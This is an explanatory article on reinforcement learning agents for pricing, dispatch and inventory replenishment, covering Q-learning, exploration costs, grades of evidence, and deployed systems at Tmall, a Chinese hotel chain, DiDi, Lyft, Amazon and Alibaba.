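# Reinforcement learning agents in pricing, inventory, trading and resource management, and how they fail

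## Reinforcement learning and the business decisions it suits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make repeated decisions from the results of its own actions. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number that measures the result, and adjusts how it chooses. The best-known successes came in board games and video games, where a program can play millions of rounds at almost no cost. Firms now use the method to set prices, order stock, bid for advertising space, dispatch drivers and run cooling plants, and researchers have tested it on trading. In these settings a poor decision costs money, and customers and competitors may change their behavior in response.

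### The parts of the problem

Suppose an agent sets the price of one product in a shop every morning. The *state* is the information it has at that point. *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (2025), a study of agents that price many related products, gives a typical list: the current price and how it compares with the median, recent sales and their trend, the day of the week and the season. The *action* is the price. In that study, the agent picks a multiplier from a limited set and applies it to the product's reference price, which keeps the price within a range around the usual one. The *reward* is the number the agent tries to increase. Here it is the day's profit, from which the designers can subtract a penalty for large price changes.

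The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, for example "charge 5 percent above the reference price on a Saturday if last week's sales were strong". The policy that earns most today may earn less than another over a month, so the agent uses a *discount factor* to weigh later profits against present ones. With a factor of 0.95 per day, a dollar of profit tomorrow counts as 95 cents today, and a dollar two weeks away counts as about 49. With a factor of zero, the agent considers only today's profit. The *value* of a state is the total discounted profit the shop can expect from that state onward under a given policy. With a factor of 0.95, a shop that earned a steady $200 a day would have a value of $4,000, because 200 divided by (1 − 0.95) is 4,000.

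The state has to contain whatever matters for predicting the next day's profit and state. Suppose the shop offered a discount last week and its regular customers stocked up. If the state leaves this out, the agent sees weak sales at the normal price and cannot attribute them to the discount.

### The Q-learning update

At the start the agent knows none of these values. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates them with a table. The table has one cell for every pair of state and action. The number in the cell is the current estimate of the discounted profit that follows if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each day the agent corrects one cell:

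new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best next value)

Here δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one day's experience moves the estimate. The best next value is the highest number in the table for the shop's state the next morning.

Suppose the cell for a quiet Monday and a price 10 percent above the reference holds 4.0, in thousands of dollars. The agent charges that price and the shop earns 0.30. On Tuesday morning, the highest-valued cell for the new state holds 4.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate of the value of Monday's choice is 0.30 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.29. With a learning rate of 0.15, the agent combines this with the old value and updates the cell to 0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 4.29 = 4.0435.

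Most of the 4.29 comes from Tuesday's value and very little from Monday's profit, which is how the method accounts for delayed effects. If high Monday prices drive regular customers away, the estimates for later days fall first. The estimate in Monday's cell then falls as the agent revisits it.

Q-learning finds the best policy in a stable environment if the agent visits every cell of its table enough times and some technical conditions hold. This guarantee fails when competitors are learning too, because the market then changes while the agent is estimating it. Q-learning is also slow. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers and 15 possible prices, in which each agent remembered only the previous period's prices. Even this small problem requires a table of 3,375 cells, and with moderate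 settings the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that reprices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of the same kind of agent, similarly argues that these agents learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

The usual remedy is to replace the table with a neural network that estimates values from the features of the state. A sale at one price then also shifts the estimates for nearby prices and for days the agent has never encountered. The agent learns faster this way, but training is less reliable. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods are sensitive to their settings and can end up with a poor policy without any sign that something went wrong.

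### Exploration and its cost

An agent that always chose the price with the highest current estimate would never find out that its other estimates were wrong. It therefore has to explore by trying other prices to learn what they yield. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks a random price with a small probability and the best-looking price otherwise. If that probability is one in ten, the shop charges a random price on about 36 days a year. If each of those days earns $60 less than usual, exploration costs roughly $2,200 a year for a single product. A very low price can also cost the shop money after that day, since customers may remember it and wait for the next one.

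Firms that explore with real customers tend to keep the trials small. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a pricing agent for a Chinese budget hotel chain. The agent tried a random discount one time in ten and, according to Rawat, never moved more than one step from the discount that looked best.

A shop can avoid many live trials by having the agent practice in a simulator, a model of the business or market that involves no real money. *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* fits a demand model to each product's past sales, then simulates purchases by adding random noise to the model's predictions. Another option is offline learning, which trains a policy only from recorded past decisions and their results. These records give little guidance about prices the shop has rarely charged.

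Many firms train a policy, then let it set prices without further learning until the next round of training. The hotel agent, by contrast, kept updating its estimates from each completed day of bookings.

### How it differs from neighboring methods

Most automatic pricing is older and simpler than reinforcement learning. A fixed repricing rule, such as "stay 1 percent below the cheapest competitor", has a policy but does not learn. A person wrote the rule, and it stays the same even when it loses money. Such rules can still be hard to beat. The *incumbent* is the rule, optimizer or human practice used for a decision before the firm introduced the agent, and the agent's value to the firm is its gain over that incumbent.

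Many firms forecast first and optimize afterwards. A shop, for example, predicts how many umbrellas it will sell next week, and a standard formula turns the prediction into an order. This works well when the decision does not affect the thing predicted, as with umbrella orders, which do not change the weather. Pricing is harder because today's price can alter tomorrow's demand and also determines which sales figures are available for the next forecast. Rawat uses this feedback to decide where reinforcement learning is warranted, since without it, prediction followed by a fixed rule is enough and costs much less to build.

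A *bandit* problem is closer to reinforcement learning. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine, and the player has to find the machine that pays best. The agent still has to explore, but today's action does not change tomorrow's situation, so it can treat each day as a separate decision. A kiosk that sells to tourists who never return faces something like a bandit problem, since Tuesday's customers don't know Monday's price. In a sequential problem, the agent also has to plan, because its price today helps determine the state it will face tomorrow.

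Language models that an owner prompts to run a business differ from these agents, although developers also use reinforcement learning to train them. For InstructGPT, a group of language models from OpenAI, the reward came from a second model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, and Rawat notes that each answer was a complete one-step problem. Once the model was in use, its parameters stayed fixed. If an owner asks a model like this to set prices, yesterday's profit can affect its choice only as text in the prompt, because no update rule turns the profit into a new policy.

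### When the sequential method is worth using

Reinforcement learning suits decisions in which actions change later conditions and some of the reward arrives late. Rawat built a small simulated market that meets both conditions. Forty customers arrive in turn, and the firm offers each a discount of between zero and 25 percent. Customers compare the offer with a reference discount, which is the average of the firm's offers so far. If the average is 10 percent after nine customers and the tenth gets 25 percent off, the reference rises to 11.5 percent, and any given discount then wins fewer sales.

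When Rawat scored the simple pricing rules, a random pick from six discount levels, including zero, replaced each rule's choice about three times in ten. A rule that maximized the margin on each sale earned a discounted total of 3.61, in units of the full price, which was no better than picking every discount at random. Charging full price, with the same randomness, earned 3.95, about 9 percent more. Planning beyond the current sale could therefore earn more in this market, but an agent trained on recorded sales earned only 3.64, capturing very little of the available gain.

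Short-sighted rules can do far worse than that. In Rawat's simulation of a fishery, a rule that maximized each period's profit earned more than the best long-run policy until it emptied the fishery, within about fifteen periods. After that, it earned about a sixth of the best policy's profit per period.

A firm can test whether a problem has sequential structure before it builds an agent. Horizon, Facebook's platform for reinforcement learning, does this by fitting a model to past records and checking whether anything in the state helps to predict the next state. If nothing does, the problem has no sequential structure, and a plain prediction of results is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem reduces to a bandit.

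The fact that decisions come in sequence does not by itself justify the expense of reinforcement learning. Rawat concludes from the systems firms have deployed that it suits decisions that recur in high volume and leave detailed records, where mistakes are limited and reversible and the existing method can take over if the agent fails. By that standard our shop is a doubtful candidate, because one product yields only 365 decisions a year. A chain with thousands of products is a better candidate. A learning agent mainly adds risk where a simple rule already captures most of the available profit.

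### Grades of evidence and kinds of failure

Claims about these agents rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest comes from *simulation*, in which the agent earns its profit in a model. *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* reports results of this kind. If the agent charges prices the shop never tried, its simulated profit depends on the demand model's estimate of how customers would respond, which nobody has observed.

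A *backtest* scores a policy on historical records. For example, Nevmyvaka and colleagues (2006) trained and tested agents that sell blocks of shares on a year and a half of order data from the Nasdaq exchange. The data are real, but they don't show how other traders would have reacted to the agents' orders, which were never placed.

In a *live trial*, the agent makes real decisions for a limited time or in part of the business, and the firm compares the results with those elsewhere. The hotel chain ran its agent in five Shanghai hotels from March to June 2015 and compared them with a weighted mix of other hotels in the city. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent relative to that mix.

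*Full deployment* means that the agent makes every instance of a decision in the firm's normal operations. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that, as of October 2025, an agent managed replenishment for every product Alibaba sold on its business-to-consumer platform. Deployment on this scale is strong evidence that a firm trusts the agent, but weaker evidence of how much the agent improves on the old policy, because no part of the business still uses that policy. According to Rawat, Alibaba had to evaluate its April 2025 rollout by comparing the agent with a simulation of the old policy.

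Reported gains differ greatly by grade. Rawat finds that gains over live incumbents range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while those in simulations and backtests range from tens of percent to more than 100 percent. The hotel result is well above the usual live range, but it is a rough estimate based on five hotels. Part of the gap is probably because a live agent competes with a system that people have tuned for years, while a simulated one often competes with a crude rule.

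Evidence of failure needs the same grading. Three kinds of failure matter most for business use. Calvano and colleagues found in simulation that agents setting prices for competing sellers can arrive at supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level at which no seller would gain by changing its own price alone. In runaway feedback, an agent's actions change the market or the records it learns from, and the changed data then push the agent further in the same direction. An agent can also break a constraint, which is a limit it must respect whatever the reward, such as a budget, a temperature range or a legal rule.

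## Pricing and dispatch systems in commercial use

A deployed agent usually controls only part of a pricing or dispatch system. On Alibaba's shopping platform Tmall, the agent chose a price within the range of a product's past prices. For a Chinese hotel chain, it chose the average discount for a night. For the ride-hailing company DiDi, it estimated how much a driver could expect to earn from each part of a city. People and older software did the rest. These systems date from 2015 to early 2022, which makes them old for this field, but their builders described them in enough detail to show how they worked. DiDi has since published newer systems, including three from 2026.

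### Tmall: learning from human prices

Tmall offers far more products than its staff can reprice by hand. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes field tests that began in July 2018 and covered thousands of products. The agent prices each product separately, once a day. Its state covers the product's current price and discounts, recent sales, the number of people who viewed the page, and competition, which the team measured through customer comments and the state of similar products. Its action is a price between the product's lowest and highest prices over a past period. One version picks from a set of price bands, and another outputs an exact price.

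Revenue on Tmall depends heavily on traffic, so the team rewarded the agent for revenue per visitor, or for profit per visitor where it knew the product's cost. If 1,000 visitors spend 5,000 yuan one day and 4,000 visitors spend 16,000 yuan the next, total revenue more than triples even though spending per visitor falls from 5 yuan to 4. For everyday goods, revenue per visitor barely tracked the price, so the reward became the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day. Revenue per visitor also leaves out people whom a high price discourages from opening the page, so the agent isn't penalized for losing them.

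Alibaba had no simulator of its market, so an untrained agent would have had to learn by mispricing real goods. The team therefore pretrained the agent on records of prices set by specialists and fixed rules, and of the results. They then scored the policy on later records before letting it set live prices. The price range was a further safeguard, though it did not rule out selling at a loss.

Testing was harder because the law did not allow Alibaba to show different customers different prices at the same time, which ruled out the usual experiment of showing the new price to a random half of customers. Liu and colleagues instead compared the agent's products with others of the same brand and category that had similar sales patterns. Human managers priced the comparison products. To check the matching, the researchers followed two matched groups under the same pricing policy for 30 days. The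 year-on-year changes in revenue per visitor were almost identical, at 1.00 and 0.99 on a rescaled measure.

In the first test the agent set markdowns on 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten items of each in stock. Managers priced 2,000 similar products. For the first 15 days everything sold at its everyday price, and both groups averaged a profit per visitor of 0.06, again on a rescaled measure. During the 15-day markdown season that followed, the agent's group averaged 0.16, while the managers' group fell to −0.04 because the managers cut prices below cost. The managers' group also brought in less revenue per visitor, averaging 0.16 against 0.22 for the agent's group.

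If the average gives each day equal weight, the managers' figure of −0.04 is negative because of one bad opening day. The team scaled profit so that the managers' profit on the first day of the season equals −1. Fifteen days at −0.04 total −0.6, so the other 14 days must have added about 0.4. The agent priced below cost on one day late in the season, after which revenue and profit per visitor both rose. An agent that plans ahead should produce this pattern, but a single episode could also be luck.

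The second test covered 1,000 everyday goods, with 3,000 matched goods as the comparison. Managers usually set those prices at the start of the month and later changed some that sold poorly, which is not a demanding baseline. Over 30 days, the year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was 5.10 times as large in the agent's group. In a further 30 days, it was 6.07 times as large for the version that set exact prices and 5.03 times for the version that used price bands. These ratios compare changes in revenue per visitor, so if it grew by one cent under the managers, it grew by about five under the agent. They do not mean that revenue rose fivefold. Alibaba did not publish the starting level, so outsiders cannot convert the ratios into a percentage increase.

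The more closely two products match, the more they compete for the same buyers, as two handbags of the same brand do. If a lower price on the agent's product takes a sale from the managers' product, the comparison counts that sale twice, as a gain for the agent and a loss for the managers.

*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes a smaller Alibaba trial with a cleaner design, which tested a simpler learning method for slow-selling products on Tmall Supermarket. The team randomly assigned 40 products to the new method and left the other 350 under Alibaba's existing policy. Random assignment kept the team from picking promising products for the test, although the products could still compete with one another. Revenue per customer rose by a larger percentage in the test group on 26 of the 30 days.

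### The hotel chain: one discount and a linear program

The agent in the hotel trial had an even narrower task. A hotel sells the same rooms through several channels, such as direct booking, membership and online travel agencies, each with its own discount. As the night approaches, it has to decide how many of the remaining rooms to offer through each. The classical method forecasts bookings and cancellations, then optimizes the allocation. The hotel chain China Lodging Group found this impractical because demand was hard to model and managers would not act on an allocation they could not explain.

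Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, had the agent set one quantity that managers already used, the average discount. The system divides the 90-day booking window into ten periods, which get shorter toward the end because about 70 percent of reservations arrive in the last three days. The state is the current period and the average revenue per room sold so far, rounded to one of eleven levels. The action is an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent. The reward is the revenue from reservations made in that period, after cancellations. The agent's table has 10 × 11 × 3 = 330 cells, so the policy is small enough for a manager to read.

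A linear program, which finds the best allocation under simple numerical limits, then divides the rooms. Suppose 40 rooms are left, and direct bookings carry a 10 percent discount while travel agency bookings carry 30 percent. If the agent recommends an average discount of 20 percent and the hotel prefers the wider reach of the agencies, the program gives 20 rooms to each channel, because more agency rooms would push the average above 20 percent. The program cannot release more rooms than the hotel has, whatever the agent recommends.

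The agent started from estimates based on three months of past reservations and explored only in small steps. For the 2015 pilot, the researchers chose five hotels at random from ten candidates. The hotels could not charge different guests different prices at the same time, so the researchers compared each one with its own weighted mix of other Shanghai hotels, drawn from a pool of 271. The comparison showed an 11.8 percent rise in revenue per available room, with a p-value of 0.009. If the system had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials.

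The average room rate rose by 5.9 percent and occupancy by 5.2 percent, but these two components of the gain are less certain, because either change alone could plausibly be chance. One hotel gained 20.8 percent, more through occupancy than through higher rates, while another gained 13.7 percent, mainly through higher rates. The gains grew during the pilot, and the chain adopted the system afterwards, although the pilot covered only five of its roughly two thousand hotels. Some of the extra guests may have come from neighboring hotels, and that part of the gain would shrink if those hotels adopted a similar system.

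### DiDi: the value of a driver's next location

Ride-hailing is a sequential problem suited to reinforcement learning, because where one trip ends affects whether the driver finds another passenger. DiDi already used a solver that collects open requests and free drivers every two seconds and finds the best set of pairs. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, kept the solver and changed the score it assigns to each pair.

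The state is the driver's location. The action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the fare. The agent keeps a table with one value per location, an estimate of what a driver there can still expect to earn. Every ten seconds it updates the table from recent assignments:

new value = old value + α × [p × (fare + δ × value of destination) + (1 − p) × δ × old value − old value]

Here p is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the trip will be completed, and α and δ are the learning rate and the discount factor. Suppose a driver is in a district with a value of $40, and a request pays $10 for a trip to a district with a value of $50. With p at 0.8 and, for simplicity, no discounting, the trip is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = $56. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first district's value rises from $40 to $41.60.

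The same table helps to rank requests. If a second passenger offers $14 for a trip to a suburb with a value of $30, that trip leaves the driver $4 better off (14 + 30 − 40). The first trip adds $20 (10 + 50 − 40), so it ranks higher despite its lower fare. The real system puts fares and location values on a common scale and weights them. It then subtracts a penalty, for example for a long pickup, and multiplies the result by the probability that the trip will be completed.

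The weights change during the day because the location values start at zero and mean little in the morning. In the simulation used to tune the system for one city, the weight on location value rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end. The system also averages fares over time so that a temporary promotion does not distort the table. A planned safeguard to adjust the minimum completion probability automatically never ran at large scale, because DiDi's infrastructure had no simple way to send it overall performance data in real time.

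DiDi tested a limited version of the new scores in five cities for two weeks, alternating every three hours with its standard short-sighted method. Each city switched as a whole, so drivers under the two methods never competed at the same moment. But each method started with drivers wherever the other had left them.

| City | Calls (millions) | Driver income | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
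| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average weighted by calls | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

Two large cities supply 86 percent of the calls, so they largely determine the average. If each city counted equally, driver income would have risen by only 0.58 percent. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that drivers and requests in small cities are so sparse that a short-sighted method already does well. Chance could also explain changes of less than 1 percent in small markets, including City V's loss and City VI's gain, because the two-week test gave each method only 56 three-hour periods per city.

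In simulation, the same method raised driver income in City I by 4.28 percent, more than twice the live figure, although the simulated incumbent was simpler. In late December 2021 DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one large city outside China. A comparison with 36 other cities then put the gain at about 5.3 percent on an undisclosed mix of performance measures. The paper argues, plausibly, that switching every few hours hides long-term benefits. But 1.34 percent is the safer figure, because the paper was published in February 2022, after only a few weeks of data that included the holiday season, and it grants that seasonal changes may have contributed to the larger gain.

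Lyft adopted a similar design, described in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). The system estimates drivers' future earnings in real time and includes these estimates in the scores used by Lyft's existing matching solver. Lyft alternated between the old and new methods for weeks in most of its markets and completed the rollout in 2021. It estimates that the change lets drivers serve millions of additional riders a year and adds more than $30 million in annual revenue. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of trips a year, so the increase is probably on the order of one percent, close to DiDi's.

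### Newer systems at DiDi

When a passenger requests a ride, DiDi's platform can briefly hold back a possible driver in case a better match appears. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that sorts each pair of driver and request into a tier, from "offer now" to "hold longest". An optimizer converts the tiers into hold times in seconds, and the team limited needless delays of good matches to 1 percent of the trips that would have been completed. Operators monitor how many pairs fall into each tier, and the system can return automatically to an earlier version. The agent is a bandit, so it is simpler than the dispatcher of 2022.

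DiDi tested EXHOLD in five Brazilian cities from December 21, 2025 to January 10, 2026, alternating every 30 minutes between it and the existing system, which used prediction models and hand-set thresholds. EXHOLD raised completed trips by 0.49 percent and driver income by 0.50 percent. The team also ran altered versions on real traffic, and some reduced driver income by several times as much as the full system raised it. Removing the parts of the reward that discourage needless or badly timed holds lowered driver income by 1.85 percent. A fixed 30-second hold for the worst tier lowered it by 3.30 percent.

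The next version, *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the hand-written reward with scores from a model trained on pairs of related decisions, such as an order that failed with one driver and succeeded with another. The agent's design and the limits on hold times stayed the same. In a 28-day test in May and June 2026, completed trips rose by 0.57 percent and driver income by 0.64 percent relative to EXHOLD. If 70,000 of 100,000 daily requests end in a trip, this is about 400 more trips a day. The system held almost the same share of order-driver pairs as before, so the gain came from choosing better which ones to hold. When the team stopped filtering out records with ambiguous outcomes, completed trips still rose slightly but driver income fell by 0.37 percent. DiDi now uses ALIGN-HOLD throughout its Brazilian market.

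### Why the lever is narrow

Nearly all these systems feed a learned number into a method the company already trusted. Other industries use the same arrangement: Alibaba's inventory agent sets a target stock level, its advertising bidders adjust one parameter an hour, Meta's bidding agent tunes an existing controller, and building-cooling agents recommend settings to the plant's own controls. The older method enforces the hard limits. For example, DiDi's solver will not send one driver to two passengers, however wrong the location values are. Managers can also inspect a single number, and engineers can quickly restore the old one.

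This division of work also helps explain the small gains, because the agent can add only what a good solver misses, mainly the later effects of today's choice. Gains were larger on Tmall, where the agent replaced managers who repriced about once a month, and in the hotels, where the chain had found formal optimization impractical. Those two cases also have the weaker test designs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the methods the agent replaced and how much from the measurement.

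One recent DiDi system gives the learned model a broader role by replacing separate stages for prediction, scoring and matching with a single model. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate stages work toward different goals, since a better prediction does not necessarily produce a better set of matches. The single model takes all the open requests and free drivers and produces the assignments directly. It is trained on past batches to reproduce the pairs that completed their trips. The paper reports consistent improvements in live tests in five cities outside China. Older software still removes pairs that break distance or service rules beforehand, and the model cannot choose a driver or passenger twice, but managers no longer have a separate score to inspect or reset.

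Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Alibaba employees wrote the main Tmall study, DiDi employees wrote the accounts of the 2022 dispatcher and EXHOLD, and all but one of the Lyft authors worked for Lyft at some point. Outsiders cannot check the results because the companies rescale or withhold the underlying figures. Companies also have little reason to report on an agent that failed, and the published failures, such as City V and the altered versions of EXHOLD, are side results in papers about successes.

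If a company tested ten useless agents and published only the best result, the published p-value would be 0.009 or lower about 9 percent of the time. The hotel result and ALIGN-HOLD's gain in driver income both have p-values of about 0.009, so they would be much less convincing if they were the best of ten attempts. ALIGN-HOLD's gain in completed trips, with a p-value of 0.00011, would still be convincing.

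## Inventory replenishment

A retailer can test a new ordering policy more cleanly than a new pricing policy. The limits on charging customers different prices do not apply to ordering, so a retailer can use one policy for half its products and another for the rest. Ordering is also easier to simulate, because order size has little effect on demand. Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com have all tried reinforcement learning for inventory replenishment.

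### The ordering problem

Suppose a shop sells about seven coffee makers a day and orders more every Monday. Each order takes eight days to arrive (its *lead time*). The state includes the stock on hand, the orders in transit and anything that helps predict demand, such as a planned promotion. The action is the quantity to order.

If the shop orders too little, it runs out before the next delivery. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15 to 23 percent of customers would wait for an out-of-stock item, so the shop loses most of the sales it can't fill immediately. If it orders too much, it ties up money and space in unsold stock.

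Alibaba measures these two errors separately. The *stockout rate* is the share of days that end with nothing left to sell. The *turnover time* is the average stock divided by average daily sales, so a shop that holds 70 coffee makers and sells seven a day has a turnover time of ten days. A policy can easily improve one measure by worsening the other, so a result is convincing when one measure improves and the other doesn't get worse. Neither measure includes the cost to suppliers when orders vary more than sales.

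The classical solution is a *base-stock rule*, under which the shop orders enough to bring its total stock, including orders in transit, up to a target. If the target is 120 and the shop has 35 units on hand and 50 inbound, it orders 120 − 35 − 50 = 35. If the total already exceeds 120, it orders nothing. The 120 units have to last until next Monday's order arrives, 15 days from now. Expected demand over that time is 105, which leaves 15 units to spare.

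The right margin depends on the cost of each error:

probability that demand stays within the target = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover unit)

If a missed sale costs $4 in profit and a leftover unit costs $1, the target should cover demand 80 percent of the time.

With steady demand, this rule is optimal if customers wait for out-of-stock items or if orders arrive at once. It is no longer optimal when missed sales are lost and deliveries take time, because it counts a unit in transit the same as a unit on the shelf. Suppose the shop has five units on hand and 80 in transit, and the delivery is running several days late. The rule still orders 35. But the shop will run out before the delivery arrives, and the customers who leave will not buy any of the 80 units later, so a smaller order would be enough.

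### Mixed results from standard methods

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, could in principle learn these exceptions. In 2022, Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested a standard method called A3C on three classic ordering problems and found it competitive with established rules. According to Rawat, A3C needed extensive tuning, and rules designed for the particular problem often did better.

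A backtest at Amazon gave a similar result. Madeka and colleagues compared policies with a hypothetical one with advance knowledge of demand, prices and delivery times. A3C and SAC, another widely used method, each earned about 71 percent as much as that policy. A base-stock rule earned 65 percent, but a version adjusted for typical lead times earned 74 percent.

Tuning is difficult because engineers have to choose many settings before training starts, such as how far each update moves the policy. *DeepStock* counts at least ten such settings for each of the two standard methods it tested. Engineers can judge a combination only after a full training run, which takes about 24 hours at Alibaba, and the same settings can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Alibaba's earlier agents, in use since 2020, also needed a separate model for each group of similar products. They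 required a dedicated team of scientists, whereas engineers and one or two scientists could maintain the older system of forecasting and optimization.

The orders are also hard to interpret. A manager can compare a stock target of 120 with sales of seven a day, but can't easily tell why the agent ordered 35. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained agent sometimes ordered more when it already had more stock. These errors occurred in situations that were rare in training, so they barely affected the agent's average score. They would matter if a change in demand made those situations common.

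### Amazon's simulator method

Amazon avoids much of the tuning by calculating directly how each order affects profit. Its simulator replays past demand, prices and costs, and works out the stock by arithmetic: last week's stock, plus deliveries, minus sales. Where a product was out of stock, Amazon estimates the missing demand from visits to its web page. Engineers can then replay the same weeks under any ordering policy. The profit in each week is

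price × (demand or available stock, whichever is smaller) − unit cost × quantity ordered

Suppose a unit costs $6 and sells for $10. Adding one unit to an order raises profit by $4 if the shop would otherwise have run short, and lowers it by $6 if the unit never sells. Every step from the order to the profit is simple arithmetic, so the software can compute these effects for all the orders in the replay. It traces them back to the neural network's parameters and adjusts each one in the direction that would have raised total profit. Amazon calls this method DirectBackprop. The agent doesn't have to try random orders to learn which are profitable.

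In the backtest, DirectBackprop earned 79 percent of the ideal profit, about 7 percent more than the adjusted base-stock rule. A simpler method, which tries small random changes to the policy and moves toward those that earn more, reached 78 percent, so much of DirectBackprop's advantage over A3C and SAC did not depend on calculating exact gradients.

Maggiar and colleagues applied the same approach to five classic ordering problems with almost no tuning. When unmet demand was lost, the agent earned 0.8 percent more than a base-stock rule at a lead time of two periods and 5.7 percent more at seven. This is consistent with the rule performing worse as more stock is in transit. Against a refined rule with separate targets for different parts of the pipeline, the gains at the same lead times were 0.3 and 3.8 percent. The agent had only past demand data, while the rules used the true demand probabilities.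 However, the products were simulated and had stable demand patterns, which are rare among real products.

Amazon also ran a 26-week live trial that randomly assigned 10,000 products to either DirectBackprop or the existing ordering system. The agent's products carried about 12 percent less stock, with a margin of error of 6 points, and revenue showed no statistically detectable change. Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence for a business use of reinforcement learning. The size of the gain is less certain because Amazon published no margin of error for revenue, and a small loss of sales could have offset part of the saving.

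### Alibaba's stock target

*DeepStock* takes a different approach and builds the base-stock idea into the agent. Its network outputs a stock target, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

order = target − stock on hand − orders in transit, or zero if that is negative

For the coffee maker, the network would output a target of 120 and the formula would give an order of 35. An untrained network with a roughly constant target already leads to smaller orders when the warehouse is full, so training starts from sensible behavior.

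The network outputs five weights, and the target is the weighted sum of short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. If the network gives forecast daily demand a weight of 15, adds a constant of 15 and sets the other weights to zero, the target is 7 × 15 + 15 = 120 for a product that sells seven a day and 10,515 for one that sells 700. Because the target scales with demand, Alibaba can train one model for slow and fast sellers together.

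Both changes make good ordering policies easier to find. They don't rule out any policy, because the network can still vary the target with the stock level. In simulated tests, the stock target kept inventory within a narrower range, so the agent encountered each situation more often and its value estimates converged sooner.

Alibaba trained and tuned several versions on 55,000 product histories from July to September 2024, then tested them on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025. The best used DDPG, a standard method in which one network estimates the value of each order and another learns to choose high-value orders. The table compares other versions with it, and positive numbers mean they did worse.

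| Method | What the network outputs | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Order | +10.10 | +6.13 |
| DDPG | Stock target, without demand weights | +6.03 | +6.46 |
| DDPG | Demand weights, without a stock target | +4.41 | −0.41 |
| Simulator method | Order | +2.10 | −1.25 |
| Simulator method | Stock target, without demand weights | +2.18 | −2.81 |

In training, Alibaba weighted one percentage point of stockout rate the same as about two days of turnover. On that scale, plain DDPG was about 26 days worse than the best version, while the simulator method with a stock target was about 1.5 days worse.

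Each version had ten training runs to find good settings, so the comparison is a fair test of what the added structure achieves with a realistic amount of tuning. Plain DDPG might not stay so far behind after a hundred runs. The test also assumed fixed delivery times and used estimated demand for days when a product had sold out.

The live results were smaller when Alibaba used the agent on more than hand-picked products. In a July 2024 pilot, the agent managed 10 percent of imported products. Relative to the other 90 percent, their turnover time fell by 9.53 days and their stockout rate by 0.83 percentage points. But Alibaba had chosen problem products with plenty of room to improve. A product that has just had an unusually bad spell tends to recover under any policy, and comparing changes between the two groups does not remove this effect.

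In April 2025 Alibaba extended the agent to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. Turnover time was one day shorter for imports and two days shorter for domestic products than in a simulation of the old policies, with no clear difference in stockouts. This comparison avoids the pilot's selection problem but depends on the simulation being accurate. The domestic gain was larger partly because the old domestic policies were cruder. Among domestic products, turnover time fell by about four days for the fastest sellers and 0.64 days for the slowest. Some of the old policies were reinforcement learning agents, so the result partly measures a new agent's improvement over older ones.

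Alibaba estimates that the rollout cut its stock by 7 percent, or 350 million yuan, from an assumed average of 5 billion. This saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, a modest amount for a system that orders more than 100,000 products.

In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20 percent shorter than in the same months of 2024. Much else could have changed in a year, so this figure mainly suggests that performance held up after Alibaba retrained the agent, which it aims to do every month and a half. At full coverage in October, the agent ordered stock for more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

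### When each method works best

The simulator method adjusts the policy to fit whole product histories, so with few histories it can fit their random variation. DDPG can extract more from a single history because it learns from each day's change in stock. *DeepStock* compared the two methods, both using a stock target, on simulated products whose demand depended on the previous day's. With ten histories for training and tuning, the simulator method's costs were 9.7 percent above the best achievable, compared with 8.3 percent for DDPG. With 20 histories, the simulator method did better, at 6.6 percent compared with 7.5 percent. In a further test of the simulator method, adding products helped more reliably than lengthening their records.

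DDPG also did better on Alibaba's 55,000 real histories, which a shortage of data cannot explain. *DeepStock* does not settle the reason, but notes that real products have far more features than simulated ones. A firm with many products and little time for tuning has good reason to start with the simulator method, which did far better than DDPG when both networks produced plain orders. DDPG is worth considering if the firm can add the stock target and demand weights and train repeatedly.

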